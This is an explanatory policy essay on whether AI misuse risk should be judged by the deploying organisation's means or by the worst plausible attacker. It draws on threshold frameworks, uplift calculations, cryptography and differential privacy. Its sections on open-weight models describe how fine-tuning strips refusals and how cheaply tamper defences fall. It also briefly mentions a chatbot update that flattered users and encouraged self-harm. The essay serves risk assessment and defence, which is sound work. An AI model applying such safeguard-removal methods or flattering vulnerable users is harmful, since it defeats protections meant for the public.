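# Whose abilities should define AI risk: the deploying actor's or the worst plausible actor's?

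## What it means to define AI risk by actor

AI developers and regulators assess a model's risk by estimating how likely it is to contribute to serious harm and how bad that harm would be. Much of this work concerns misuse, where a person uses the model to help make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, for example. An estimate of misuse risk depends on assumptions about who that person is, what they already know and what resources they can get. Changing those assumptions can change the assessment of the same model from harmless to unacceptable.

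The same AI model might be used in three settings. A hospital runs it on its own servers, where a few dozen doctors use it to summarise case notes. The company that trained it also offers it to the public as a monitored online service, with filters that block some requests and staff who can suspend accounts. Later the company publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained network, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters are the same in all three settings, but the settings differ in who can access them and whether anyone can withdraw that access. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a company running a service can update its filters, monitor how people use the model, cut off access or shut the system down. It loses these powers over any copy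 of the weights that someone has downloaded.

There are two broad ways to decide whether a model is too risky. An actor-relative definition allows the same model to be risky in one party's hands and not in another's. The version that matters most for policy considers the deploying actor, the organisation that runs a model for its own purposes or offers it to users. If a hospital deploys a model, for example, the risk is whatever the hospital and its doctors might do with it. A worst-case-actor definition judges the model by the plausible actor who could do the most harm with it, regardless of the developer's intended users. In the hospital's case, the assessor asks what a terrorist cell or a hostile state would do with the same weights. "Plausible" is open to interpretation, and an assessor who accepts that no such actor could get into the hospital's servers ends up close to the actor-relative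 answer.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) stated the actor-relative view plainly in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying the context of use. A reply from the same year, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepted part of this but held that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, also treats risk as changing with deployment conditions rather than as a fixed score attached to a model.

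None of this settles the dispute, because a worst-case assessor also specifies a context, one that includes the most dangerous plausible attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that someone can misuse any given model. The remaining dispute is about which people an assessment should consider.

The developer trains the model and decides how to release it. The deploying actor runs it or offers it to others, and a user sends it requests. A thief obtains the model's weights or someone else's account without permission. A threat actor is a person, group or state that might use the model to cause serious harm, and can have any of these roles.

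A threat actor has to be a thief or a rogue insider to use the hospital's model, but can use the public service just by opening an account. The developer of the public service is usually the deploying actor as well, so "the deployer's abilities" could mean either those of the company's own staff or those of the public it serves. If the weights are downloadable, a threat actor can run the model at home and so becomes a deploying actor too. The two definitions therefore nearly coincide for downloadable models, and they disagree more sharply about models whose access is controlled in some way.

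### Four choices that people run together

An assessor of AI risk makes at least four choices, and can change any one without changing the others. Arguments that seem to be about whose abilities count are often about a different one of these choices.

The most obvious choice in defining AI risk by actor is whose means to assume, and these include more than skill. Zhang proposes describing a threat actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Company policies tend to reduce these to a reference actor against which a threshold is defined, such as a novice with basic technical training. Some policies don't specify even a reference actor. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of a threshold for automating attacks on well-defended targets that doesn't specify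 whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. Testers who never try the model with expert attackers may then underestimate the risk.

The same gap affects elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's abilities. Suppose a model solves a hacking task about once in a hundred tries. Whether that counts as a success depends on how many failed tries the attacker has the time and money for, so a test can only be realistic for a particular attacker.

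An assessor also has to choose a baseline, which is the set of tools and knowledge the actor has without the model. Uplift is how much the model improves the actor's speed, scale or chance of success, and marginal risk is the risk the model adds over the baseline. Two assessors who both use a novice as the reference actor can still reach opposite verdicts if one gives the novice a search engine and the other adds last year's AI models. Developers use quite different baselines, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

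A risk estimate also depends on whether the assessor counts safeguards. Traditional risk management separates inherent risk, the level before any mitigation, from residual risk, the level after it. Two assessors can report very different figures for the same attacker if one removes the public service's filters and the other leaves them on. This choice is easily mistaken for the choice of actor, because a restriction on who may use a model is itself a safeguard. An assessor who judges the hospital's copy by its doctors alone assumes that the passwords, staff vetting and server security all work.

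Who carries the legal duty is a separate question from whose abilities define the risk. A law could define a model's risk by what a terrorist might do with it and still place the obligation on the developer, the hospital or both. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that developers should, morally, bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones, but they saw no legal tool for enforcing this. As a modest first step, they proposed that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, be required to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That duty would fall on the deploying actor whichever attacker the risk assessment assumes. European data protection law raises a similar problem, since whether a person counts as identifiable from data depends on whose means of identification the law considers.

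### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The choice of actor affects a safety rule differently depending on what the rule measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, a distinction the field now uses. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a law or company policy requires more safeguards or stops a release. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Such a limit might be that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

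Other industries have long used limits of the second sort. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

AI companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds because testers can measure what a model does far more easily than they can estimate how people will use it. The Frontier Model Forum's industry issue brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), cites this advantage but concedes that such thresholds may miss how people would use a system after deployment. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object more strongly in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, arguing that capabilities are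 only the source of the risk and that a threshold on them does not measure the risk itself.

Capability thresholds and risk thresholds treat actors very differently. A capability threshold might ask whether the model could significantly help a novice make a known biological weapon, but it mentions the novice only to set the level of difficulty. A risk threshold must also account for how many such novices exist, how many would try, and whether any of them can access the model. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether large-scale harm was possible, not how likely it was. This can make the thresholds too strict, since malicious actors may lack access or society may have strengthened its defences. A capability threshold used alone therefore leans towards worst-case thinking, even if nobody intended it to.

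Risk thresholds have a serious weakness too, because they depend on poor estimates of risk. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence on how many malicious actors there are and what they are capable of. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then models the paths from capability to harm to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions rely mainly on it.

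In practice the link is often missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, gave OpenAI's framework 16% for setting a risk tolerance. The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not explicitly tie its capability thresholds to that definition.

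### Adding up the harm

Putting actors into a risk estimate takes only a short formula:

*added harm = sum over actor groups of: attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × severity*

This calculation is similar to but simpler than the one by Murray and colleagues, who multiply the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. They do this once for the case with AI and once for the case without it.

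A hypothetical example shows how the definitions differ. Suppose three groups each attempt an attack in the same year, and all of them can use the model. Suppose also that every successful attack does the same damage, so the total damage depends only on the number of successes.

| Actor group (all figures invented) | Attempts | Success without the model | Success with the model | Extra successes |
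|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| Specialists | 5 | 2% | 6% | 0.20 |
| State programme | 1 | 90% | 91% | 0.01 |
| All groups | 106 | | | 0.30 |

A rule that assessors should consider the worst plausible actor could mean any of three actors unless it specifies how to measure "worst". The state programme has the highest absolute ability, succeeding about nine times in ten with or without help. The specialist gains the most percentage points from the model on a single attempt, at four. The novice has the largest relative gain, a tenfold increase in the chance of success.

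Defining risk by the state programme gives the strangest result, because it is the most dangerous actor in the table but the one the model helps least. A test that measured uplift only among state experts would show almost none, so a model that adds 0.29 successes through all the other actors could pass. Ratios are also misleading. Koessler and colleagues want increases in risk expressed in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

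Specialists account for the most extra successes on these numbers, but different assumptions could change the ranking. The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, and a useful model may lead more people to try. If another 200 novices tried and also succeeded 0.1% of the time, novices would account for 0.29 extra successes, more than the specialists' 0.20. Severity matters too, because if a successful state attack did more than twenty times the damage of a specialist's, the state's 0.01 extra successes would outweigh the specialists' 0.20.

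Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, attempted a calculation of this type using estimates drawn from case studies, interviews and forecasts. In the scenario, a lone attacker or a group of up to five engineers a virus and starts an epidemic, with a future AI system coaching them through the laboratory work and planning. Among roughly 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, the share able to make the virus would rise from 20% to 40%. Among some 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, it would rise from 1% to 11%. The increase in percentage points is larger for the biologists, but there are so many more graduates that about two million of them would become newly capable, compared with 30,000 biologists.

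Righetti also assumes that the graduates become more likely to try. Under these assumptions, the AI system raises the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures are judgements about a hypothetical system, and the 1% estimate has a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. The pattern may not hold for other harms. In the nine cyberattack scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), AI does not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more.

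The last factor is access, which differs across the invented model's three settings. As downloadable weights, the model adds the full 0.30. It adds less on the monitored service, where the figure would be 0.06 if filters and account bans removed four-fifths of the help each group would get. In a vetted hospital with no attackers on the staff, it adds zero.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the hospital's copy leaks to all three groups at the start of the year. The expected addition is 5% of 0.30, or 0.015, and all of it comes from people the hospital never approved. An assessor who considers only the hospital's own staff reports zero, in effect treating a leak as impossible, while one who assumes the attackers already have the weights reports 0.30, in effect treating it as certain. The calculation covers only one year, but leaked weights would remain available after that.

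Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this reasoning to estimate the cyber harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They divide attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled opportunists to states, and give each tier an exposure figure for each kind of release. The figure is the product of the attackers' access to the model, the capability the model retains, how much they can use it and their chance of escaping detection, plus a term for leakage.

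Under the researchers' central assumptions, a public service adds about $68 billion of harm a year and open weights add about $136 billion. Trusted access, in which only vetted users get the model, adds about $300 million, and purely internal use adds less than $10 million. The researchers guessed the exposure figures to show how the method works, and the dollar amounts deserve little trust.

The breakdown of harm by attacker is more informative than the totals. On the public service, 73% of the added harm comes from the two least skilled tiers, through phishing, fraud and common malware. Identity checks keep out nearly all of those people but work less well against states, whose agents can pose as legitimate customers. So the paper's figures imply that, under trusted access, about half of the remaining harm comes from the middle tier, criminals able to take over a company's whole network.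 Anterola and colleagues write that, to replace the guesses, auditors would have to measure how often identity checks pass the wrong person, how often users get round a model's refusals, how often outsiders take over accounts and how well the developer protects its weights.

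## The case for judging by the worst plausible actor

Without the measurements that Anterola and colleagues want from auditors, a developer must make an assumption about who will use a model. People who favour a worst-case-actor definition think the developer should assume it will be the plausible user who would do the most harm. Their argument has four premises: some releases are irreversible, attackers select themselves, developers cannot list every user, and a standard that varies by user makes it easier for developers to choose convenient assumptions.

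The most important reason to judge by the worst plausible actor is that a developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over three million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected gpt-oss, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. A developer that wrongly withholds weights can still publish them later.

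Copies of a model's weights also remain available after testing ends. Casper and colleagues note that longer reasoning and fine-tuning on a few examples can make a model significantly more capable than its developer advertised. An attacker may therefore get more out of the same weights in three years than any tester could on release day.

The self-selection premise concerns who the attackers are. Suppose a model has ten million users and one in a million wants to cause serious harm. The developer can learn very little about those ten from the typical user, who is harmless. The ten also choose their own route. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attackers were pairing automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". If a developer guards nine routes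 well and one badly, the attackers' chances depend mostly on the badly guarded one. Attackers' ability to choose their route can also weaken the case for restricting a model, since those who have another model just as good will lose little.

Developers cannot list every user of an open-weight model, because other people modify and redistribute it and nobody monitors its use centrally. Even a list of *types* of attacker can miss something. *A principled approach to defining anonymization* (Altman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team from Harvard and MIT prepared student records from the online learning platform edX for release. To protect students from several types of attacker, the team tried in several overlapping ways to make each record match at least four others. The combined methods still left 245 students with unique records, and some classmates could identify 120 of the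 students who had posted on course forums.

The last premise is about incentives. Developers usually assess their own models and want to release them. If the result depends on the expected users, the easiest way to lower the estimated risk is to assume less dangerous users. Altman and colleagues see a similar weakness in European guidance on personal data, which counts the value of a house as personal data if it will be used to set the owner's tax, but not if it will only illustrate local property prices. They object that it is often difficult or impossible to anticipate and control what people do with a figure after its release.

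All four premises apply to downloadable weights. They apply less well to the hospital's private copy in the earlier example, unless someone steals it, because the hospital can switch that copy off and knows which doctors have accounts.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have long planned for attackers who know more than the defender would like. In an 1883 article on military cryptography, August Kerckhoffs set out six principles for a cipher system. The second, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that a system must not require secrecy and "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". The modern version is that a cipher's security must come only from its key, the secret setting that sender and receiver share, and that designers should assume everything else is public. Users can change a key much more easily than they can replace a whole system.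 Petitcolas concludes more generally that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon defended the assumption that the enemy knows which cipher system is being used. Real codebreakers often don't know this, but Shannon called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the enemy will probably find out eventually. He also thought that it conceded less to the enemy than it seemed to, because an enemy who is unsure which of three ciphers is in use can treat that choice as part of the unknown key.

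A cipher that meets Kerckhoffs's principle stays secure after its design leaks, as long as the key stays secret. Meeting the principle makes a system only slightly less useful, and openness can even make it more useful. Altman and colleagues give the example of the US Census Bureau, which swapped some details between household records to protect privacy but kept the rate of swapping secret, so researchers could not properly correct their analyses for the swaps. The secrecy did not prevent attacks either. In 2018 the Bureau found that its published 2010 tables were enough to reconstruct the sex, age, race, ethnicity and detailed location of 46% of the population.

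Protecting messages against an enemy with unlimited time and staff is much harder. Shannon defined perfect secrecy as the case where intercepting a coded message does not change the enemy's estimate of what it says. He proved that this is possible but requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so users must produce new key material at least as fast as they write. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! possible keys (about 4 × 10²⁶), yet about 30 letters of coded English are usually enough to determine the message. Shannon therefore treated practical secrecy separately, as a question of how much work it takes to break a system. So even cryptographers assume the attacker is limited: he knows the system but lacks the key and can do only a finite amount of work.

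On a hosted AI service, the weights and the company's passwords serve roughly as the key. An attacker may know how the filters work and still be unable to remove them. A developer that publishes the weights has no equivalent secret, so any safeguard has to work against someone who can inspect and change the whole model.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Casper and colleagues argue that assessors must judge open-weight models after this kind of tampering. Someone who runs the model at home can leave out the filters. Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove, but an attacker can undo them by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on chosen examples. People have already shared thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled in this way. Testing the model as released therefore gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could get from it.

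The survey found little reason to rely on current defences. When outside researchers attack models trained to resist tampering, the best defences last for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even if a model withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to break its defences, although it's unclear how hard it would be to get the necessary training data.

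Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data looks more promising, but the results conflict. Some researchers greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats this way, while others found that filtering did not work for gpt-oss. One model that had never learned the material could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers. Filtering may therefore protect well against novices who have no sources, but poorly against people who know which papers to give the model.

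Few developers report testing altered models. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families, each from a different organisation, and found such tests only for gpt-oss, which OpenAI fine-tuned as an attacker might before releasing it. Other developers may have run tests without publishing them. Casper and colleagues also warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation.

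Tampering tests measure what an attacker can get from a model, which may differ greatly from the harm the model adds. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones. They also say that keeping models closed could hinder science or concentrate power. The open release of DeepSeek's R1, for example, let independent researchers study safety on a model close to the state of the art.

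### Privacy against any attacker

Statisticians face a similar problem when they publish figures based on confidential records. An attacker can combine the figures with other knowledge that the publisher can't discover. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the strict goal that access to a database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not learn without it.

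In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) proved that no useful database can achieve this against every attacker. In their example, a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and an attacker knows that a woman named Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The clue alone reveals little, but combined with the published average it gives her exact height, even if her record is not in the database. To prove the general case, they construct a similar clue for any useful release, in effect by encrypting a secret about someone with the published information as the key. They call the attacker who holds this clue "arguably contrived", but conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself".

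Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, had already proposed a more achievable goal, which is to limit the *increase* in risk that a person incurs by taking part. The publisher adds random noise to the results. For any two databases x and y that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results, the publishing procedure A must satisfy:

*Pr[A(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(y) is in S]*

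The number ε (epsilon) sets how strict the protection is. If ε is 0.1, a result that appears 10% of the time with one version of Alice's record must appear between about 9% and 11% of the time with any other version.

Under differential privacy, an attacker with any prior beliefs will draw almost the same conclusions whether or not the database includes Alice's data, as Kasiviswanathan and Smith showed in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008). This guarantee does not depend on the attacker's computing power, according to the *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023). But the attacker may still learn something about Alice. If a study shows that smoking damages the lungs, an insurer may raise her premium because she smokes, and would do so even if she had stayed out of the study. NIST, the US standards institute, issued guidelines in 2025 to help organisations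 judge broader promises, such as a vendor's claim that its software makes re-identification impossible.

Stronger protection makes the results less accurate. At ε = 0, changing one record cannot affect the probabilities of the results. Changing one record at a time can turn any database into any other of the same size, so the results would then contain no information about the data. A larger ε allows more accurate results but weakens protection, and *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) leaves the data holder to weigh the two. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) suggests that assuming a weaker attacker might justify a less strict definition with practical advantages.

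### Which actor is the worst

The worst-case view cannot simply define the worst actor as the most capable one. Its hardest problem is the state programme in the earlier worked example, which was the most capable attacker but got the least help from the model. If an assessor counts all the harm such a state could do while using a model, every model fails, even a spell-checker, but if the assessor counts only what the model adds for the state, nearly every model passes.

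The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave attackers no new capability. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. An assessor who looked only for new forms of attack by the most skilled groups would have missed most of this change.

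A better definition of the worst actor is the one for whom the model adds the most harm. The earlier formula for added harm held the number of attempts fixed, so it needs a small change:

*added harm = (attempts with the model × success rate with it − attempts without it × success rate without it) × severity*

Suppose a criminal gang attempts 100 attacks a year and 2% succeed. A model then lets the gang attempt 1,000 a year at the same success rate, so its successful attacks rise from two a year to 20. A test that measured only the success rate would find no uplift.

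The assessor works this out for each plausible group and takes the largest result. This can miss harm spread over several groups, because a model may stay under the limit for each group but exceed it in total. A regulator concerned with total harm needs the sum, but can use the worst group as a quick check, since a model that exceeds the limit for one group has already failed.

Differential privacy works in a similar way. It covers attackers with any knowledge, but counts only the difference that one person's data makes. If a study's findings would lead an insurer to raise Alice's premium whether or not she took part, the increase does not count against the study. Likewise, an assessment of a model's risk should count only what the model adds to a state's existing weapons programme.

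An AI developer has to guess more than a data publisher does. The mathematical bound holds for every attacker, so a publisher can avoid "losing sleep wondering exactly what the adversary knows", as the later paper *Differential Privacy* (2014) puts it. An AI developer has no comparable bound and must estimate how each group would do with and without the model. The revised standard therefore brings back some of the guesswork, and some of the room for convenient assumptions, that worst-case standards are supposed to avoid.

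### What "plausible" must exclude

Even the revised standard would forbid almost everything if assessors could imagine any attacker they liked. A group might have a pathogen, a laboratory and a plan, and lack only a translation of one manual. A translation model would then add the entire harm of the attack. Assessors could invent such a group, like Dwork and Naor's contrived attacker, for almost any useful ability. The Irish data protection regulator raised a similar concern in a dispute over WhatsApp, warning that a zero-risk approach would leave "very few, if any, processes achieving anonymisation". The European Data Protection Board still found that WhatsApp's data in the dispute was not anonymous.

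One way to exclude contrived attackers is to estimate how many of each type exist. The group missing one translation then counts for almost nothing, while science graduates without laboratory experience count for a lot because there are millions of them. These estimates will be poor, and because added harm is proportional to the number of attackers, assuming ten times too many makes the estimate of harm ten times too high. Errors mattered less in Shannon's theory, which also relied on probabilities that nobody knows exactly. He found that only extreme errors made much difference, partly because his measures were logarithmic.

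Another approach is to assume a fixed level of skill for the attacker. In 2012 the UK Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, described a "motivated intruder" for testing whether people could be identified from supposedly anonymous data. This intruder is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public documents, and makes enquiries, but has no specialist skills such as hacking. Altman and colleagues think these limits produce a weak standard. The limits also go out of date, particularly for AI, because an intruder who can't hack may now be able to run a cheap model that can.

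A limit based on cost would probably last longer, though assessors would still have to revise it as computing became cheaper. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this onerous enough. Almost anyone could plausibly carry out an attack that costs tens of dollars. If the attack required a new training run costing hundreds of millions, the plausible attackers would mostly be states and large companies.

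An assessor has to look further ahead when the developer can't reverse the release. A company that runs a hosted service can reasonably leave out attack methods that nobody has developed yet, because it can change or withdraw the model when they appear. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the plausible attackers include someone who uses an old copy years later with better tools. That person may also have better models by then, in which case the old copy would add less harm.

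## The case for judging by the deploying actor's own means

A worst-case rule is hard to justify for the hospital's private copy. The doctors who use it don't want to build a weapon, and treating them like a terrorist cell would deprive their patients of some benefit without obviously protecting anyone. People who want to judge a model by the deploying actor's own means generalise from cases like this. They think a model has no level of risk by itself, because serious harm also requires someone who intends it, the materials and money to carry it out, and an opening, such as a badly guarded computer network.

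*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares gaining the ability to cause harm to climbing a ladder to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are whatever the actor can use to get there, including expertise, staff, money and materials, and every actor starts with some of them. AI can add rungs by writing code or working out why an experiment failed, but a model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't provide the centrifuges. The same model might therefore make a harm feasible for a state programme while leaving a novice far short of it.

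Musheno's example from biology is a 2026 study in which researchers used AI models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 designs and got 16 working viruses. This required specially trained models, DNA synthesis, extensive laboratory screening and their own expertise, none of which a novice would have.

Engineers have long assessed safety in context. For example, they judge a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. Researchers studying the most advanced AI models more often work "upstream", asking whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a blog essay, applies the downstream view to an extreme case, a program that can only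 label a photo "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however clever the model inside it. That restriction is a good reason not to worry about the program, but it would no longer apply to someone who copied the model out.

A worst-case rule can also take useful tools away from people who would use them safely. If a developer withholds a model because criminals could hack with it, defenders lose it too. After an intrusion in July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. AI systems in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. CSIS therefore recommends that governments secure access to advanced models for defenders, and trusted access is one way to do this without giving everyone else the same help. The argument works best where defenders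 can act quickly, so it is stronger for software, which a company can patch within days, than for disease, because no health service can vaccinate a country that fast.

The last argument is that it seems unfair to give the hospital duties that depend on what a stranger might do. The hospital can vet its staff and lock its servers, but it can't retrain the model or stop a stranger from misusing a different copy.

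### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor begin by arguing that a model often lacks the information needed to distinguish a harmful request from an innocent one, because an attacker can ask for help without revealing its purpose. A phishing email, for instance, may be an ordinary message telling the reader to click a link before a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which isn't included in the request. To stop the model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails.

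They think the same problem affects more serious harms. Information on how to make pathogens is already on the internet, and a would-be bioterrorist has more trouble getting raw materials, growing cells without killing them or becoming infected, and spreading the result. Most of the questions that come up are about synthetic biology in general, so a model guaranteed never to help a bioterrorist would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering.

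Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could help a propagandist, who could have it summarise real news accurately and then add their own misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that developers can't leave decisions about misuse to the model, and that most defences belong at the places where attackers use its output. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They think red teams, the testers who play the part of attackers, should stop asking whether anyone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. Red teams should instead find out what new attacks a model makes possible, so that defenders get early warning, and should measure its marginal risk. Narayanan and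 Kapoor would give this work to outsiders, because a developer that turned its own model into the best hacking tool it could might discover a danger it had no way to fix, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them. They first listed intimate images of adults made without consent too, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the person consented. They still consider it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, since users lose much less from this than they would if developers blocked all emails. That brings their view close to that of the reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*.

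The point about missing context is weaker now than it was in 2024. Someone who asks for a single email can hide its purpose, but hiding the purpose of an attack is harder when the model carries out every step. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves said red teams should look for an automated attack of this sort, from scanning social media profiles to covering the attacker's tracks. CSIS cites a May 2026 report by Britain's AI Security Institute that the length of hacking tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. Attackers can still split the work into innocent-looking pieces, though this takes more effort.

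The essay also gives little support for considering *only* the deploying actor, because the phishers, bioterrorists and propagandists it discusses are all people the developer never intended to help.

### Attackers in NIST's draft guidelines

The US government took a similar view of misuse in January 2025, in the second draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025; NIST AI 800-1), which is mainly for developers, says that misuse risk depends partly on malicious actors' "motivations, resources, and constraints". It also depends on how companies build models into applications and on society's defences. Causing serious harm often takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. The attacker may already have a better tool, and controls on dangerous materials may affect the risk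 much more than the model does.

NIST seems never to have finalised these guidelines. In March, NIST (2026) still listed the second draft as current, but it also listed the 2024 draft that the second one replaced. In November, NIST asked for comments on its related draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the heading NIST now uses for its AI work.

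Under the 2025 draft, a developer writes threat profiles before training a model. Each profile covers who might misuse the model, the tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what harm would follow. A criminal organisation and a state might use the same ability to find software flaws differently, so each needs its own profile. The developer then estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm, considering how many such actors exist and how willing and able they are to act.

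For chemical and biological weapons, the U.S. AI Safety Institute separates states from other attackers and suggests three profiles for non-state attackers: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. Developers can assess each one's laboratory experience, available time, access to materials and ability to use AI models, including by stealing weights and bypassing safeguards.

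Testing a model against these profiles is difficult. A developer may not have the time, infrastructure or niche expertise that a real attacker would have, and acting out the attack may be dangerous or unethical. A red team may therefore fail at a task that a real attacker would complete. The Institute recommends comparing the red team's expertise, resources and time with the attacker's and making up for any shortfall. For example, a developer could give the team greater access to the model or divide a hard task into easier parts. The Institute also suggests a safety margin to allow for what attackers learn after release, with a larger margin for harms that are more severe or less certain.

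These recommendations make the Institute's approach closer to a worst-case one than it first appears. The Institute wants developers to estimate each attacker's real means, but to assume a stronger attacker where they can't. Its guidelines also cover models based on capability, so a sufficiently capable model is covered even if the developer only offers it with safeguards against dangerous uses.

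### The weak form and the strong form

In its weak form, the claim that risk depends on an actor's means covers every actor who could realistically use the model, including thieves. The strong form covers only the deploying actor.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and the Institute's draft support the weak form. So does CSIS, which wants tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. The weak form leads to the sum over actor groups in the earlier worked example and is close to the revised worst-case standard, though supporters of the two can still disagree about how much to trust an estimate that a dangerous group won't get access.

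The strong form is a real alternative to worst-case thinking and has the advantage of simplicity. A hospital can describe its own staff fairly accurately but has no good way to count the world's cybercriminals.

### Good intentions and poor security

Suppose the hospital has honest doctors but poor security. Staff share passwords, former employees keep their accounts, and anyone on the internet can reach the server. Its doctors have the same goals and skills as those at a well-run hospital, so an assessor who looks only at the doctors will give both hospitals the same rating.

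A supporter of the strong form could reply that security is one of the hospital's means, so the unguarded server counts against it. But to decide how much the server counts, the assessor has to consider what a thief could do with the model, which is the weak form. Poor security matters little if the model is useless to criminals and a great deal if it would help them attack a power grid. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends the same approach to theft, with developers considering the motives and sophistication of possible intruders as well as the threat from insiders. If a model would be safe only while it stayed secret, the institute says developers should build it only once they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft.

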